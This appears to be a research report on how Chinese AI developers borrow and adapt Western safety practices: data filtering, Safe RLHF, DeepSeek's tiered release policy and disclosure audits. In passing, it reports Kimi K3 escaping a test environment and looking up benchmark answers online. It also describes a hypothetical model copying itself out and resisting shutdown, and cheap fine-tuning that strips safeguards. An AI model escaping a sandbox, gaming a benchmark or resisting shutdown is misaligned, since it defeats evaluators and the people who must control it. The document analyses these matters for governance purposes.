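Tencent made a similar choice for Hy4, released on November 4, 2026, limiting its cybersecurity training data to what Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) calls "defensive" content. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and probing them for weaknesses, but kept material on finding software flaws and helping to fix them. These categories are hard to separate because finding a flaw is a large part of preparing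 an attack. Tencent itself describes proof-of-concept work, in which a researcher demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, as a priority within its defensive data.

Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. This is a stronger claim than Moonshot's, but Tencent gave less evidence for it. Moonshot published scores for versions with and without the removal, so readers can see its effect. Tencent announced its conclusions and promised a system card. A low score for Hy4 might come from the choice of data or from the model being weaker.

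Neither Maier's account of Moonshot's announcement nor the coverage of Tencent's mentions any credit to foreign research. Both companies could have borrowed the idea, since *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI's statements came out more than a year earlier and both surely employ people who read such work. But the best-known Western studies concerned biological and chemical weapons, while Moonshot was responding to a hacking ability it had measured in its own model. K3 had also attracted scrutiny in August, when it escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore had enough reason to arrive at the idea independently. Tencent announced its data choices less than two weeks after Moonshot did, so it must have planned the training earlier, but it may have followed its Chinese competitor in publicising them.

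Anthropic may have limited the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, without either company intending it. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, meaning that it trained K3 on that model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that this could explain why K3 was good at most things but poor at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so its model's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. If so, the effect was temporary, because K3.1 Pro learned to exploit software flaws through further training, and Moonshot had to remove some of that ability.

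### Western use of Chinese safety work

Researchers at Peking University published BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset for safety training, in July 2023. In ordinary preference training, a person may have to choose between a useful but dangerous answer and a polite refusal, and the choice does not record why. The researchers asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. BeaverTails contains about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe or unsafe, and about 362,000 comparisons of answers.

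In October 2023 members of the team used this idea in a method called *Safe RLHF*. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then looks for the most helpful behavior that keeps average harm below a limit. In practice, training rewards each answer according to

helpfulness − *λ* × harm

and adjusts *λ* along the way. If the answers are too harmful on average, *λ* rises, and once they are safe enough it falls. Suppose a detailed answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while a cautious one scores 6 and −1, where a negative number means safe. With *λ* at 0.5, the detailed answer wins by 7 to 6.5. With *λ* at 1, the cautious answer wins by 7 to 6. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

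The Chinese method builds on American work. It extends RLHF, and the team tested it on Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made from Meta's LLaMA. American developers then used the Peking University datasets to test their own safety classifiers. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested WildGuard on them in 2024, and IBM did the same with Granite Guardian, a family of classifiers that it offers to businesses. The licence for BeaverTails, one of the datasets, forbids commercial use, which discourages companies from training their products on the data.

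American developers have made more use of Chinese methods that also improve performance. NVIDIA used one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to build the reward model that scored answers during the preference training of its Nemotron 3 Nano model. The French developer Mistral trained its Magistral reasoning model in 2025 with a modified version of GRPO and credited DeepSeek with the method. Mistral wanted better reasoning, but any developer with GRPO working can also use it for safety training.

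There is less public evidence of Western companies using Qwen3Guard, a classifier that covers 119 languages. Alibaba published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so an American company could run the classifier on its own servers without disclosing it. The company could also ignore the category for political topics. Another obstacle, the citation studies suggest, is that American researchers may not look at Chinese work as often.

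### American products built on Chinese models

A company that builds on an open-weight model can adopt the safety choices of the model's developer without reading anything about them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama models. Some American companies have since come to use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged building its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

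Price and control explain most of this. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the Chinese models as cheaper than closed American ones, easy to customise, and available for companies to host themselves. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) also treats them as a cheaper alternative, one that could undermine an American strategy built on the most powerful models. Safety can occasionally be the attraction. The opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to argue that closed models are not inherently safer.

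How much safety training a product inherits depends on which version of a model it is built on. Developers often publish a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no preference training, alongside a chat model that has had it. Removing material from the initial training data affects both models, but only the chat model has learned to refuse requests. Further training can unintentionally weaken those refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models somewhat more likely to answer dangerous requests. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of its safeguards.

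Some companies deliberately remove training from models they adopt. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. DeepSeek had taught the model to refuse political and dangerous questions in much the same way, so anyone removing the political refusals has to take care to keep the model refusing dangerous questions.

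An American company that hosts a Chinese open model becomes responsible for its guardrails. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) argues that the popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

### Chinese readers of Western safety writing

Essays for a general audience discuss ideas about risk, which technical reports mostly leave out. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western essays. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each in China: *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The other two, *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, probably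 reached hundreds of thousands.

Most of the coverage took the essays seriously, and 85% of the sources described them without taking a position. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The omissions look like choices by individual editors, since the original essays are freely available in China.

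Chinese readers therefore get the argument that advanced AI could escape human control, without much of the argument that America must win. The drafters of the Chinese safety commitments were also selective in what they borrowed from Seoul. These omissions may help the safety ideas spread, because an engineer in Beijing can more comfortably agree with an essay on loss of control if it does not call their government an enemy.

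Readership of *AI 2027* is weak evidence of adoption. View counts don't show whether any readers train models, and someone alarmed by it may respond by working faster. The article draws on Matt Sheehan's research to describe how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers absorb foreign debates and bring them into discussions about regulation. That process could take years, and its results would be hard to trace to one essay.

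American engineers who don't read Chinese depend on a few English-language sources to follow the Chinese debate. One is Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, whose October 2026 issues covered Moonshot's limits on hacking and DeepSeek's methods for stopping AI agents from cheating on their tasks (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026).

### When laboratories stop publishing

This kind of borrowing depends on developers describing what they do, and many now describe less. OpenAI gave no details of the training method in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in a launch post with no information on the training data or computing power, although the company had published a full technical report on Kimi K2 the year before.

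A rival can often work out the general idea on its own. The details that would save it months are harder to guess, such as Alibaba's finding about how much original text to mix into preference training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 also included a section on methods that had not worked, which other laboratories could avoid repeating. People can learn some of this know-how only by working together, but much of it could be written down in an appendix.

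Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, can only partly replace published research. The new model may learn to refuse certain requests, but its developer won't learn which principles produced the refusals, what the safety training cost, or where it failed. The model may also copy the rival's mistakes. Adoption would be less reliable than with published research, and harder for outsiders to detect because there would be no citation to follow.

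Chinese openness is not guaranteed either. Webster cites a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for open source and also for security and control, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, outsiders would find it harder to misuse their models, but Western researchers could no longer inspect the results of Chinese safety training or build on them.

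Some secrecy protects people, because if a developer published the full list of what it had removed from its training data, attackers would know exactly what to put back. But the developer could still publish test scores for versions with and without the removal, as Moonshot did. Rivals could use those scores to judge whether the technique's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, without getting any of the removed material.

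## Company commitments and frontier risk policies

In a frontier risk policy, a developer states in advance which severe risks it will test for and what it will do at each level of risk. A technical report, by contrast, describes what the developer did to a finished model. Publishing a policy is only the second level of adoption, a promise to use safety research, but outsiders can compare that promise with those of rivals and later with what the company releases.

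### The first policies

Anthropic published the first frontier risk policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its numbered levels are modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level lists the protections required for a model with a given ability. For instance, if a model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to secure the weights against theft and block that kind of misuse before releasing the model. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not do this in time. In May 2025 it applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out through testing that the model had this ability.

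OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That is fast for direct competitors, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which Zhipu signed, made publishing frontier risk policies an international norm. The companies promised to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

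*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind with its parent company, and the others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Neither Zhipu nor the French developer Mistral is on the list, although both signed the Seoul commitments. A comparison table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists a policy for each of five Western developers and none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. Almost a year after the deadline, Zhipu had therefore still not published the policy it promised in Seoul.

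### What the Chinese commitments left out

The seventeen companies that signed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 did not promise to write their own policies. Unlike the signatories of the Seoul commitments, they also did not promise to set red lines. Singer (2025) identifies this as the main difference between the two texts in a comparison for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

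That promise is the most expensive part of the Seoul text because it is the only part that could force a company to withhold a finished model. Under the decision rule for adoption, companies would drop it first. Chinese developers may have had other reasons for dropping it, though. Most were behind the frontier in 2024 and may have thought that red lines mattered only for other companies. They may also have expected the government to decide which models were too dangerous to release, since it already reviewed their chatbots before public launch.

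### A Chinese method for setting red lines

In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. An evaluator using it considers where a model is deployed, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write malicious software is less dangerous on a computer with no internet connection than when a criminal group uses it.

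Under the framework, a developer should strengthen its protections and restrict access when its model crosses a yellow line, which is an early warning, and suspend development or deployment when the model crosses a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to seven areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that do AI research without adequate control. None of the models it tested crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory updated the assessment in February 2026.

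It is unclear whether the Chinese team took the idea for this framework from abroad. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had published a method with almost the same title, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), five months earlier. Both methods take a developer through identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and deciding who is responsible. But Campos and colleagues took these stages largely from older risk management in other industries, and the Chinese team could have done the same. The two teams could also easily have chosen such a descriptive title independently.

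Red lines are better evidence of borrowing, because the Seoul text had already asked companies to set them. The Chinese framework also has domestic sources. Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under this principle, safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The framework most likely combines a foreign norm with a local principle, which would make it easier to promote in China.

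### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026 is a 12-page summary that refers to version 2.0 of that framework and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the company will apply the policy.

DeepSeek first tests a model in each of the four areas. Its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As Liu explains, a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to do so poses a different risk from one that is inclined to.

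DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities with those of the strongest current open-weight models and the current frontier models that companies offer through controlled services. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
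| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, apply protections, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Get the committee's approval and document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test every open-weight candidate without the guardrails it uses on its own service. The company approves hosted and open-weight releases separately, so it can put a model on its website and keep the weights private. For L2 models, it prioritizes protections that still work after release.

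DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global, but otherwise the company's staff make the decision. The teams that run safety evaluations must be organisationally separate from those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to play down an unfavourable result.

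### A hypothetical model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek combines its tests into a score out of 100 for each risk area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The scores below are invented, and the real assessment relies on judgement as well as test results.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
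| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 80 | 52 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |

The new model averages 65.5, well below the frontier model's 77.5, but its loss-of-control score puts it in L3 for that area. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website if guardrails made the risk acceptable. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to show that the model stayed far enough from the red line without those guardrails.

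A red line might be a model that can copy itself to outside servers and keep running when people try to shut it down. If the new model copied itself in 2 out of 50 trials and never survived a shutdown, the committee might decide that it was far enough from the red line. If it did both several times, it would have reached the red line, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private. DeepSeek could pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. If retraining cut the loss-of-control score from 72 to 66, the model would fall to L2, but DeepSeek would still need the committee's approval.

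The policy would probably not have restricted the DeepSeek model that Concordia AI assessed in November 2026. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested, so it would have been in L1 for all of them. However, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, and a successor that did as well across a wider set of tests could reach L2 for cyberattacks.

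### Thresholds that move with the competition

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for open weights, because publishing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is better at hacking. But the comparison also means each release can loosen the conditions for the next one.

In the example, the strongest open-weight model scores 70 for cyberattacks. If the new model's weights are released, the open-weight reference rises to 78. A rival model scoring 77 is then in L1, though it would have needed committee approval a month earlier. The frontier reference also moves, so a model scoring 86 would be in L3 today and would drop to L2 once a closed model reached 95, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

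DeepSeek partly addresses this. Its assessments must record both how much a model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the cumulative total, which gives evaluators a reason to notice a series of small increases. The red lines are also supposed to stay fixed when the references change. But the tier rules require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so a second-best model could avoid it.

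### Comparing the texts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with European AI law. It names four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a current American policy, uses the same four as headings.

| Text | Severe risks | How it sets levels |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Measurable tiers that each developer defines |
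| Concordia framework, version 1.0 | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation; several forms of loss of control | Yellow and red lines |
| OpenAI | The same four as the EU Code | Risk tiers for each area |
| DeepSeek | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers relative to other models, plus red lines |

DeepSeek's policy shares details with the EU documents that make independent invention much less likely. The four matching headings alone could be a coincidence, since most researchers worry about those dangers. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, whereas Chinese officials more often use the phrase about banks. The Act identifies such models by their "high-impact capabilities", and DeepSeek's policy covers "high-impact dual-use" ones.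 The Code traces risk to a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and circumstances that let it act). DeepSeek lists capabilities, behavioral tendencies, available resources and the deployment environment. Both documents also require a safety margin.

DeepSeek's drafters very probably used the Code or a text that drew on it. Concordia AI is the most likely intermediary, though DeepSeek's lawyers could have read the Code themselves. DeepSeek leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, which version 1.0 of the Chinese framework also omits from its main areas. This small difference from the Code suggests that the drafters drew on the Chinese framework.

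This explains fairly well where DeepSeek's policy came from. American companies invented the document type, governments spread it through the Seoul summit, and European drafters gave it much of its present vocabulary. Chinese organisations then combined that vocabulary with their own concepts. American developers have borrowed from Europe as well. OpenAI's headings for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them follow the Code's stages. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has a footnote crediting the Code for some of its terms. By then, METR (2025) had made borrowing easy by releasing a template, based mainly on the Code, that anyone could copy without permission.

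DeepSeek adapted these ideas mostly for open weights. Separate approval for each channel, tests without guardrails and a preference for lasting protections all reflect its inability to recall a model once people have downloaded it. Its comparison with other models also resembles a provision in the European Code, which lets a developer do less work on a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The Code requires the reference model itself to have acceptable risks, while DeepSeek only requires its open-weight reference to be the strongest.

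### What DeepSeek did not promise

The Code asks for "clear and measurable thresholds", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). DeepSeek's boundaries between tiers are measurable, at least for a given set of tests, but the safety margin is not a fixed number. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin for L3 models. Outsiders could therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how large it was.

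DeepSeek promises more disclosure than before. Every model card must name the risk areas assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the release decision. It must also describe the model's design, distribution and licence, much as the Code's documentation form does. The requirements 程 reports do not include computing power or energy use, which the European form covers.

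DeepSeek's protections include licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four risks, but it has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. DeepSeek would have to add conditions to that licence for the terms to bind someone who downloads a model.

The policy's two release channels also leave out internal use. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to write code for its successor, without publishing the weights or offering the model to customers, and loss of control could begin during that time. The measures reported for an unacceptable risk apply to the release and include no promise to stop training.

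### GLM 5.3 and Qwen4-Max

Two other Chinese companies chose more restricted releases in 2026. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba launched its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, in November without publishing the weights.

A staged release makes a model available to some users or through some channels before others. This can give a developer time to find dangerous behavior while it can still change the model or restrict access. DeepSeek's policy asks the company to consider a staged release for L2 models. Staging also makes commercial sense, because a company short of chips can add users gradually, and a few weeks of exclusive hosting bring in revenue before competitors can host the same weights. Zhipu's staged release would count as the fifth level of adoption if safety tests had set the timetable, for example if Zhipu had delayed a stage after a bad result, but the staging alone doesn't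 show that they did.

The case for a safety motive at Alibaba is weaker. Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed continued an existing practice. Charging for the best model while giving away smaller ones is a common way to sell cloud services. TechNode reported that Alibaba opened a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. Opening weaker models and keeping the strongest closed is what one would expect under DeepSeek's tiers, but a company interested only in revenue would do the same.

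The evidence would be much stronger if a developer withheld the weights of a model it had planned to open, cited a test result as the reason, and lost customers to a rival. Moonshot came closer to this than Zhipu or Alibaba did with their releases, because removing hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data reduced the model's measured ability.

### Why the announcements came together

Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all announced restrictions or safety measures between late October and early December 2026. The most striking foreign examples came too late to explain these announcements. OpenAI described its training pause on November 18, after Moonshot and Tencent had limited their models' hacking knowledge. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced measures to slow down on December 1, two days before DeepSeek's policy appeared, which is hardly enough time to write a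 policy and set up a committee. Older Western policies influenced what DeepSeek wrote, but they had existed for up to three years, so they do not explain its timing.

Improvements in model capabilities explain the timing better. A developer that sees a jump in hacking ability in its own tests, as Moonshot did, has reason to act without looking abroad, and developers with similar training methods would see the jump at about the same time. Such independent responses account well for the restrictions on hacking, but they do not explain why DeepSeek used European categories or published a policy instead of keeping it internal.

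Chinese authorities had recently made it easier for companies to publish their evaluations. In September 2025, experts told DIGITIMES that official wariness about AI risks made companies keep these evaluations quiet. A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned about AI systems that improve themselves. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed by 陈 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies and said that companies that follow it would earn more trust from users. Once officials had discussed these dangers in public, companies took less political risk by doing the same. The subject had already gained some prominence in July, when more than 20 experts and policymakers met at a forum in Shanghai to release reports on frontier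 risks and discuss agents that escape control, according to 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee also appears to have a domestic origin. Chinese rules on the ethics review of scientific research, in force since December 2023, require committees of at least seven members. DeepSeek has the same kind of committee with the same minimum. Because that number is arbitrary, the match suggests that DeepSeek drew on the Chinese rules rather than on EU regulation or American companies' policies.

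Overseas customers may have mattered more to DeepSeek than to the others. A European business that builds a product on DeepSeek's weights needs information about the model, and the new model cards would supply some of it in a familiar form. Demand from such customers explains little of Tencent's decision to limit Hy4's hacking knowledge, since Tencent earns most of its revenue in China.

An explanation based on incidents fits Moonshot best, since Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment two months before the company announced a more restricted successor. Concordia AI published its shutdown results for DeepSeek's model only a week before the policy, and DeepSeek did not review the findings beforehand.

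Most plausibly, stronger models gave all these companies a reason to act in the same months, and official approval made it safer to talk about doing so. DeepSeek then drew much of its policy's form and language from foreign texts. If Chinese developers with few foreign customers publish similar policies in 2027, overseas business will seem even less likely to be a cause.

### Changes in the American policies

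While Chinese developers were moving towards written policies, two leading American companies made theirs more flexible. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause on its own if it could not make a more powerful model safe in time. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, less careful ones could end up ahead.

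Neither change shows that American safety practice has become weaker overall. Anthropic still postponed a training run in November 2026, although its old promise no longer required it to. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but its current framework has a tier system for harmful manipulation. The most likely reason is European law, since the headings closely follow the Code.

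Rankings in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also moved in both directions, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last, although it is based in the region with the strictest AI law. DeepSeek received its grade five months before it published the policy.

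These changes affect what a rival can copy. A Chinese developer that had imitated Anthropic's policy in 2023 would have promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, while one that imitates the American policies of 2026 will find more exceptions for competition. DeepSeek's tiers and OpenAI's clause now have the same weakness, in that a careless release by one company can lower the standard another has to meet.

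## Disclosure records and tests of released models

DeepSeek's policy requires every model card to summarise the model's safety results, which would be a large change for a Chinese developer. SemiAnalysis, a California firm that researches the chip and AI industries, found published safety results for 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the audit.

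| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result that matched a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None | 813 | 94.9% |

The middle two rows are calculated by subtraction from the published totals. Results published after a launch can't help customers decide whether to use the model at launch. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but published its detailed account of the model's safety in September, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper.

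### Minor releases and private tests

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025, the smallest of which had 0.6 billion parameters and could run on a phone. Few people would expect Alibaba to test whether that model could help make a biological weapon. A developer that tested only the largest of eight models and published the result would have a share of 12.5%, even though it had tested the model that mattered most.

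If one in ten of the 857 releases was a major new model, and all 31 results were for major models, then 36% of major models would have published safety results, and about 10% would have had them at or before launch. Even on these generous assumptions, most major models would have launched without published safety results. The total includes releases from 2021 and 2022, before any company had a frontier risk policy, so yearly figures would be more informative.

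SemiAnalysis counted published results, but a company may test a model without publishing anything. Chinese companies must do some testing to register a public chatbot. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and a large set of sensitive questions that the model must answer acceptably. These requirements mostly concern content, such as politics, violence and discrimination, so a model could meet them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

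It is much less clear whether Chinese companies privately test for dangerous abilities. The forum post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs such tests before each release, but estimates a less than one in five chance that they are as good as the best available tests. The audit is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers seldom publish safety results, but much weaker evidence that they seldom test for dangerous abilities.

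### American developers on the same scale

There seems to be no equivalent count for American developers, whose record also has gaps. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. A count of every small model from Google and Meta would probably produce a low share too.

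The AI Agent Index comes closest to a shared count of safety disclosures. It covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or writing code with little supervision. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of these agents have their own published system card. Most of the 30 come from the United States or China, so Chinese developers are probably not the only ones leaving out safety documents.

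Counting companies instead of releases gives a fairer comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) examined seven developers and found that three of the five American ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities. The other two, Meta and xAI, had not, and neither had the two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

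The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For its index, staff collect public documents and send companies a questionnaire, and outside experts then grade each company in several areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who are seriously worried about advanced AI. They may be harsh graders, but that should affect American and Chinese companies alike. The reliance on published evidence is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it lowers the grades of companies that test their models but don't disclose the results. DeepSeek, for example, could improve its grade by publishing any test results it already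 has, without making its models safer.

American companies had the best overall grades in the December 2025 index and Chinese companies had the worst. The gap between the countries was smaller on plans for controlling very powerful AI. Newswav's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu got an F in that area, but so did Meta and xAI, and no company did better than a D. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk.

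In the July 2026 edition, which gave DeepSeek a failing grade, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. A rival could copy all of OpenAI's tests and still fall short of the fifth level of adoption, at which a result changes a release decision.

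### Tencent's system card

Within weeks of the audit, Chinese companies began to disclose more. Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4, the model whose cybersecurity training data it had limited. The card includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls a first for a major Chinese AI company.

Tencent's system card is good evidence that the company borrowed a foreign norm, because it could have reported its tests in many other forms. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and several American developers have since used the same name for similar documents. The content of the tests is weaker evidence of borrowing, since all developers face much the same dangers and Tencent's own security specialists could have designed the tests.

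When Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4, it said it would release the weights and the system card "in the coming days", so SemiAnalysis's method would count the result as late. But a company cannot recall published weights, so the release of the weights is the more important deadline for Hy4. Hy4 also needed some tests that its predecessors did not, because it is Tencent's first model in the series to interpret images (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). A model trained to refuse a written request may respond differently when the request is in a picture.

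Adding Hy4 to the audit would raise the share from 3.6% to 3.7%. The total includes so many old and minor models that the share would hardly change even if every leading Chinese company started publishing system cards. A better measure would be how many companies publish results for their strongest model before releasing it.

Thorbecke also reports that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. These reviews make it more plausible that Zhipu staged the release for safety reasons.

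### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Outside tests give much better evidence about the fourth level of adoption, an effect in a released model. The most detailed outside test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the findings.

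These terms gave Concordia AI more freedom than some evaluators of American models have had. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms in late 2025. In exchange for access to a model before release, evaluators had to get OpenAI's approval to publish and give it the final say over which of their findings went into its system cards. But Concordia AI's report appeared about three months after the date in the model's name, too late to affect the original release.

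Concordia AI benefits from a good relationship with DeepSeek because it earns its income by advising AI companies and helped write the framework that DeepSeek's policy refers to. But it also wants European regulators to accept it as an evaluator, which gives it a reason to be strict. It published several findings that were unfavorable to DeepSeek.

The testers compared the model with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with three rivals: Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Their main findings on what the model can do and tends to do are below.

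| Risk area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests and may make laboratory problems easier to solve |
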